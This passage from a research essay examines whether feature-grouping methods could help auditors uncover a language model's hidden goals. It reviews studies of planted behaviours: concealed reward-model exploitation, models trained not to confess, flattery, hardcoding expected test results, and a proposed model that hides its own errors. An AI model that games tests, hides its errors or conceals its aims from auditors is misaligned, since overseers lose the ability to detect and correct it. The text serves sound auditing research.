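Most of these experiments used short template sentences with clear names and one-word attributes, and open models that are much less capable than today's leading ones. The results show that models can use binding IDs and pointers, but provide less evidence about how models keep track of people in a long, loosely written conversation, where the same person may appear as "Alice", "she" and "my manager". Models that reason in text before answering can avoid some difficulties by restating a complicated sentence as several simple ones.

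The experiments also concern things that the text describes, whereas an auditor wants to know about the model itself. Bogdan and Lindsey came closest to testing this. They wrote conversations in which the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, and in some, each also described itself in the first person. The model stored the assistant's self-description in the same way as a description of anyone else, with no special place for information about itself.

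But the researchers wrote the self-description (for example, "I wake at dawn without alarms"), so it was not something the model had learned about itself. Feng and Steinhardt distinguish links that a model forms while reading, which must be in its activations, from facts it learned in training, which are in its weights. If a model acquired an aim in training, the prompt need not mention it, so there may be no pair of words for a binding ID to join.

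## Whether grouping by synchrony could help audit a model's goals

A model might represent the statement "the assistant hides the error and the contractor reports it" or the statement "the contractor hides the error and the assistant reports it". Both involve the same five features (assistant, contractor, error, hiding and reporting), so an auditor who has only a list of active features cannot tell which statement the model represents. If the assistant is the model itself, only the first statement is a cause for concern.

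Grouping would be enough to show who hides an error and who reports it. If the "assistant" feature shares one tag with "hiding", and the "contractor" feature shares another with "reporting", the auditor can tell that the assistant hides the error. The error belongs to both groups, which a unit with a single phase cannot show, but the auditor can leave it ungrouped because there is only one error.

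Grouping features by synchrony doesn't show who hides the error from whom. The features of "the assistant hides the error from the contractor" all belong to one event, and they form the same group when the contractor hides the error from the assistant. Because synchrony is symmetric, the method would need separate units for the one who hides something and the one it is hidden from, like the role units in Shastri and Ajjanagadde's model. Even with the roles right, the auditor still has to find out whether the model plans to hide the error itself or is only processing text about an assistant that did.

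### How sparse autoencoders produce a list

Auditors often get their lists of features from sparse autoencoders. A model's activations at one token form a vector **x**. The autoencoder turns it into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds **x** from that list. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, write the two steps as

$$F(\mathbf{x}) = \tau\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,F(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_d$$

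The matrix W_e measures how well the activations match each feature, and τ sets weak matches to zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt vector is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and, in the version that *Position* (2025) describes, penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero.

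Researchers, or another language model, then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the result as a list of active features at every stage of the computation. The paper says some features may stand for whole propositions, and others for attitudes such as uncertainty, but an autoencoder does not sort them into these types.

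The autoencoder makes a separate list for every token, which preserves some of the pairing. At the word "hides", the model may have copied in information about the assistant but not yet have processed the part about the contractor. An auditor who pools the lists for a whole text loses that pairing. Separate lists help less at a position that summarises several clauses, such as the final full stop.

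### Duplicate features and hidden ones

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, asked what happens to such lists if a model represents relations as well as features. A plain sum of vectors is the same for a duck perched on a capybara as for a capybara perched on a duck. A model could preserve the difference by transforming each vector according to its role before adding them:

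$$\mathbf{r} = A\mathbf{x} + B\mathbf{y}$$

Here the matrix *A* might mark whoever is on top and *B* whoever is underneath. An autoencoder trained on many such sums would probably find two directions for "duck", one for each role. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. In their idealised case, a model with *m* concepts and two roles produces 2*m* features.

Echo features would be useful to an auditor who knew which role each one marked, but they are misleading if both are just labelled "assistant". They could also spoil experiments. Suppose a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's features to the current token, and an auditor finds a feature for deception in this copy. The feature may predict deceptive answers well, yet removing it may change little because the model relies mainly on the original. The auditor could then wrongly conclude that deception plays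 no part in the answer.

The opposite risk is that important information never shows up as a feature. If a model binds concepts by multiplying their vectors, *m* concepts allow *m*² pairs, so 10,000 concepts allow 100 million. Most pairs would be too rare in the training data for an autoencoder to learn. Binding IDs may be even harder to find. They only have to differ from one another within a text, so they could in principle be different in every text, and no direction would recur often enough to become a feature.

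Wattenberg and Viégas describe these arguments as conjectural. In Feng and Steinhardt's experiments, the same binding IDs did recur from text to text, but those texts followed templates, and free text may be less regular.

### A feature for the whole combination

The auditor may not need to group anything, because the model may have a single feature for "the assistant hides an error". Autoencoders do find features for some combinations. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) trained one on 2,000 sentences in which a name could be either the subject or the indirect object, as in "John gave Mary a book". For each of 16 names, at least one feature was much more active when the name had one of these roles than when it had the other. But the training data consisted entirely of such sentences, so training strongly favored separating the roles.

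Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested a general theory of how models form these combinations. In a tensor product representation, a model multiplies every number in the vector for a filler, such as the assistant, by every number in the vector for its role, then adds up the results for all the pairs. Suppose assistant is (1, 0) and contractor is (0, 1), while the one who hides is (1, 0) and the one who reports is (0, 1). The two statements then become

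$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

with fillers in the rows and roles in the columns. Simply adding the four vectors would give (2, 2) for both.

Zhang and McCoy used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs, and looked for features such as "actor as subject". They scored a feature by how often it was more active in a sentence with the pairing than in one without it. Ordinary sparse autoencoders scored 94% to 98% in three language models. They also built artificial patches from the theory, such as one that replaced a linguist with an actor as the subject. These patches changed the models' answers almost exactly as patches from real sentences did, with correlations above 0.999, so this structure affects what the models do.

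Role features make the list much more informative. If repeats are allowed, the template has 77 × 77 × 5 = 29,645 possible sentences, but 77 + 77 + 5 = 159 features are enough to describe them all, including who saw whom. Role features still would not show who hid the error in the earlier example, because that text has two subjects and two verbs. Swapping the assistant and the contractor leaves the features "assistant as subject", "contractor as subject", "hide as verb" and "report as verb" unchanged. Telling the statements apart requires either grouping or more specific roles, such as "the one who hides". Zhang and McCoy also specified the roles themselves, and all their sentences had the same structure.

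The size of an autoencoder's dictionary partly determines whether it includes a more specific feature. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), features in larger autoencoders are often combinations of features in smaller ones. An auditor studying the same model could therefore find a feature for "the assistant hides an error" with a larger autoencoder but only separate features for its parts with a smaller one.

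The features being grouped can also be unstable. Bolik and colleagues reasoned that a yellow shovel is still a shovel, so putting "yellow" in front of the word should add features without removing any. Sufficiently wide autoencoders did this on artificial data. In real models, some of the noun's features disappeared as the researchers added up to five adjectives, and the changes in features did not match people's judgements of how much the meaning had changed. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the model has stopped representing a concept, and a grouping method has to handle features that appear and disappear.

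The reply is most convincing for a goal that a model pursues often, because an autoencoder is more likely to learn a combination that recurs. A rare plan involving several parties is harder to detect.

### What has found planted goals

To test auditing methods, researchers train a model to pursue a hidden goal and see whether auditors can discover it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three discovered it. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke the behaviour and searches of the training data. The team that failed could only prompt the model.

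Such a contest is hard to repeat because people who know the answer cannot play again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator instead of teams of people, and 56 models instead of one. They used two methods to plant 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and two methods to train the models not to confess. The investigator could chat with a model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses.

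With chat alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% without using the model's internals. This tool used another model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

There were exceptions. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which listed features for AI governance and criticism of government. With two of the black-box tools, it found this in 15 of 16. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder listed features for the format of programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code.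 The features showed the topic but not the relation between the tests and the answer. A grouping that preserved this relation might have helped.

Binding was less clearly the obstacle for a model that gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. No tool that used the model's internals helped find this habit. But the autoencoder tool took its features from 50 general prompts. If nobody in those prompts claimed to work at Anthropic, the relevant features may never have been active, and grouping can't recover features that are absent.

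*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer success for autoencoders. The researchers planted three goals, including promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, in models from two families. They then ranked features by how much more active they were on prompts that brought out the goal than on control prompts. The feature for the planted goal came first in all six runs, and the texts that activated it most strongly named the goal. The method found the goal from a single feature, without grouping. But an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which prompts to compare, as the researchers did.

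*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the way a model acquired a planted behaviour also strongly affects how well interpretability tools reveal it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for clinical settings. Success in finding these biases without internal tools correlated strongly (0.79) with how readily a model put its bias into words. Results for planted goals may therefore be weak evidence about goals that emerge by themselves.

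Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. They turned thousands of such experiments into a test of whether a predictor, itself a language model, could tell from a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt whether the edit would change the behaviour.

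Sparse autoencoders did not improve the predictions, and neither did two tools that describe activations in ordinary language. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the concept that the edit targeted and the behaviour. For one tool, the researchers checked whether the output also stated that one caused the other, and it did so for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The predictors therefore had the relevant features but not the relation between them. Grouping the features would not have supplied that relation, because a shared tag for "names that suggest a range" and "wrong range" would not show that one causes the other.

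None of these accounts reports a success from grouping features by entity or role. Auditors who found the goal did so by provoking the behaviour, searching the training data, comparing prompts or noticing an informative feature.

### Grouping by co-activation

The closest existing analogue of synchrony in a language model comes from Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They grouped features that were active at the same tokens. In each layer of Gemma 2 2B, they kept the five strongest features at every token of a prompt. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their strengths correlated above 0.9 across the tokens, removed features that are active in more than 1% of ordinary text, and treated each connected set as a group.

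A feature with strengths 0, 4, 0, 2 over four tokens correlates perfectly with one whose strengths are 0, 8, 0, 4. Any two features that are active only at the same single token also correlate perfectly, whatever they represent. In a short prompt, grouping features by co-activation can therefore be little more than grouping them by position.

Deng and colleagues tested the groups by switching one off and amplifying another. When they replaced the group for China with the group for Nigeria, the model answered a question about China's language with "English". The table shows how often such changes produced the intended answer.

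| What they replaced | Facts about countries | Translating words | Transforming verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept, such as China | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| The relation, such as capital city | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The groups for countries were also consistent. Prompts about China's capital and China's currency produced the same main group for China. Verbs worked less well, and steering worked best when the researchers used groups found for that particular verb and task.

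The method formed the groups without labels, but working out what they stood for took effort. The published feature descriptions were unreliable. None of the groups from prompts about Spain contained a feature described as about Spain. The researchers identified country groups by switching them off and seeing how the answers changed. For translations and verbs, they had to combine several groups.

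These experiments do not test binding, because each question concerned one country and one relation, which could be paired in only one way. A harder test would mention the capital of China and the language of Nigeria in the same prompt and check whether each country was grouped with its own relation.

### Grouping by cause and effect

An attribution graph shows how features or neurons contributed to a particular answer, with an arrow from each one to those it influenced. These graphs can have hundreds of nodes, which researchers used to group by hand. For example, when a model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they would find one group for Dallas, one for Texas and one that promoted the answer "Austin".

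Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated this. For each neuron, they measured how much each word of the prompt contributed to its activity, and how much the neuron contributed to each possible next word. Two neurons belong together if they are similar in both respects. If *a* is the similarity of their inputs and *c* the similarity of their effects, the combined score is

$$\frac{2ac}{a + c}$$

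For similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 0.18, whereas an ordinary average gives 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in different directions therefore tend to end up in different groups.

The groups predicted some effects of interventions well. Llama 3.1 8B gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When the researchers switched off the group for capital cities, the model's top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%.

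They also examined a prompt that can lead this model to tell someone to take five leftover pills at once. The model normally gave harmful advice in 28% of responses. Switching off a group that responds to the word "pills" and promotes caution raised this to 88%. Switching off a group that responds to the user's complaint about "ridiculous" advice lowered it to 12%, while doubling that group's activity raised it to 90%. Switching off a third group eliminated harmful advice, but Arora and colleagues think that this group handles following instructions in general. Stopping a behaviour by switching off a group therefore doesn't prove that the group represents the aim behind it.

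Other methods group the nodes by what they mean. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) asked a language model to sort the features using descriptions of them. The model found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 prompts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) used fixed rules instead. As a control, it compared the effect of changing a group with the effect of changing other features that had as much influence on the answer. This checked that the grouping mattered, and not just the influence of the features.

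Unlike synchrony, the arrows in an attribution graph have a direction, but it is the direction of cause and effect inside the model. An arrow from "assistant" to "hides" means that activity in the first contributed to activity in the second, not that the assistant does the hiding.

### Five requirements for a useful grouping

To help audit a model's goals, a method of grouping features should preserve roles, because the auditor needs to know who does what to whom. It should predict what happens when someone changes a group, since otherwise the groups may only describe the data. It should hold across contexts, because a goal can affect behavior in many situations. It should find groups that nobody named in advance, since the auditor does not know the goal. And it should work on already trained models, because those are the ones that need auditing.

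| Requirement | Phase-based networks | Co-activation | Attribution graphs | Binding IDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserves roles | Only with separate role units | Untested with competing pairs | Shows causes, not who does what | Links pairs; roles need more |
| Predicts interventions | Partly: disturbing phases harms SyncNet | Well for countries, poorly for verbs | Yes, in a few tasks | Yes, in short texts |
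| Holds across contexts | Untested in language models | Mostly for countries, less for verbs | Little tested beyond related prompts | For some tasks, not others |
| Finds unnamed groups | Yes, for objects in images | Yes, but people interpret them | Yes, for a behaviour chosen in advance | No, researchers choose the pairs |
| Works on trained models | Not shown for language models | Yes | Yes | Yes |

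No method meets all five requirements. Binding IDs have the best evidence that the model uses the grouping, because swapping the IDs makes the model swap its answers. They also come closest to letting auditors read out statements. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024), Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt used a similar kind of binding to decode statements such as "Greg is a nurse" from a model's activations. In some cases, the decoded statements matched the text even when the model's answers did not. That would be valuable in an audit, but the researchers had to supply the possible types of statement, and the statements described the text rather than the model's goals.

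Co-activation and attribution graphs are better suited to finding something unexpected. Both assume that features or neurons are sensible units to intervene on, and *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) gives some support for this assumption. It tested whether the effect of removing several features together equals the sum of their separate effects, in 18 combinations of model and behaviour. In all 18, the effects were closer to additive for sparse autoencoder features than for random directions in the same space.

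Phase-based networks do worst on the last requirement. No published study appears to use phase or synchrony to group the features of a trained language model, or to audit one. Two recent papers come close. *Kuramoto Attention* (2026) builds a language-model layer with explicit phases and couplings, in which each update is a synchronisation step, but this is a new layer to train, not a way to examine an existing model. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* measures how closely tokens align from layer to layer. With random weights, alignment rose from 0.19 to 0.80. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87 through all twelve layers. Alignment that is high everywhere does not pick out groups, just as neurons that all fire together do not show which objects are present. The paper also measured whole tokens rather than features.

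Researchers can add phases to a network after training it. Reichert and Serre did this with their Boltzmann machine, but that network handled only simple images, and Löwe and colleagues found the method unreliable.

### A test with a planted goal

A direct comparison of the methods would need two goals that involve the same features. Researchers could train one copy of a model to hide its own errors and report the contractor's, and another copy to do the reverse. They would then give both copies prompts in which an error is discovered, and record the activations just before the reply so that the answer does not reveal the goal.

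Each method would group the features from some of these prompts. A predictor would see the groups and then predict, for new prompts about other kinds of work, whether each copy will report the error. A prompt would count as a success only if the predictor was right about both copies. If the lists of features are the same for both copies, a predictor with only the list must give the same answer for each and will score 0%. Guessing separately for each copy would score 25%. With 200 prompts, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the test could detect fairly large differences between methods.

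If the plain list did much better than 0%, that would mean training had created a feature for the whole combination, such as "hiding one's own mistakes", and the auditor would not need grouping. The test would therefore also show how often the reply about combination features is right.

To test whether synchrony itself helps, researchers could treat each active feature as an oscillator, set the couplings from how often features are active together, and run the Kuramoto model until the phases settle. They should then apply an ordinary clustering method to the same couplings. If its groups predict behaviour as well as the oscillators' groups do, the oscillators added nothing to the information in the couplings. Random groups of the same sizes would show how much any grouping helps, and a predictor that uses only the prompts would show whether looking inside the model helps at all.

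The predictor should also forecast the effects of interventions before anyone carries them out. If a method groups the feature for hiding errors with the feature for the assistant, regrouping it with the feature for the contractor should make the model report its own errors. Changing equally influential features outside the group should have less effect.

Whoever forms and interprets the groups must not know the planted goal. Researchers should plant it in several ways, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that behaviours planted with documents describing them were easier to discover than those planted with example conversations. If the method succeeds, researchers should also test it on behaviour that nobody planted, because the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested on such behaviour gave no benefit, though they had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviour.

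### Models built to be inspected

Synchrony might be more useful in a model that developers design around it, because an auditor could then read the groups directly instead of inferring them. In SyncNet, for example, modules communicate only through messages weighted by phase. Seven modules form 21 pairs, so an auditor would need just 168 numbers to see how strongly every pair was connected over eight steps. In a transformer, by contrast, each attention head has its own weights for every pair of tokens.

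Grouping by synchrony can help an audit only if the model's computation depends on the groups. SyncNet's largely does, since its accuracy collapses when the phases stop evolving. But Willems and colleagues have no evidence about larger systems, and someone still has to interpret the messages, which are vectors. A module could also combine "assistant" and "hides" within its own content, and the phases would not reveal the combination.

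Developers of a language model with phases would face the same problem on a larger scale. They would have to ensure that features interact only through the groups, then check that swapping the phases of the assistant and the contractor changes who hides the error in the model's answers. They would also have to show that phases have an advantage over other ways of grouping features. Without any synchrony, an auditor could inspect the explicit groups in a network with separate slots, or in the version of SyncNet that chose its connections by content and performed about as well.
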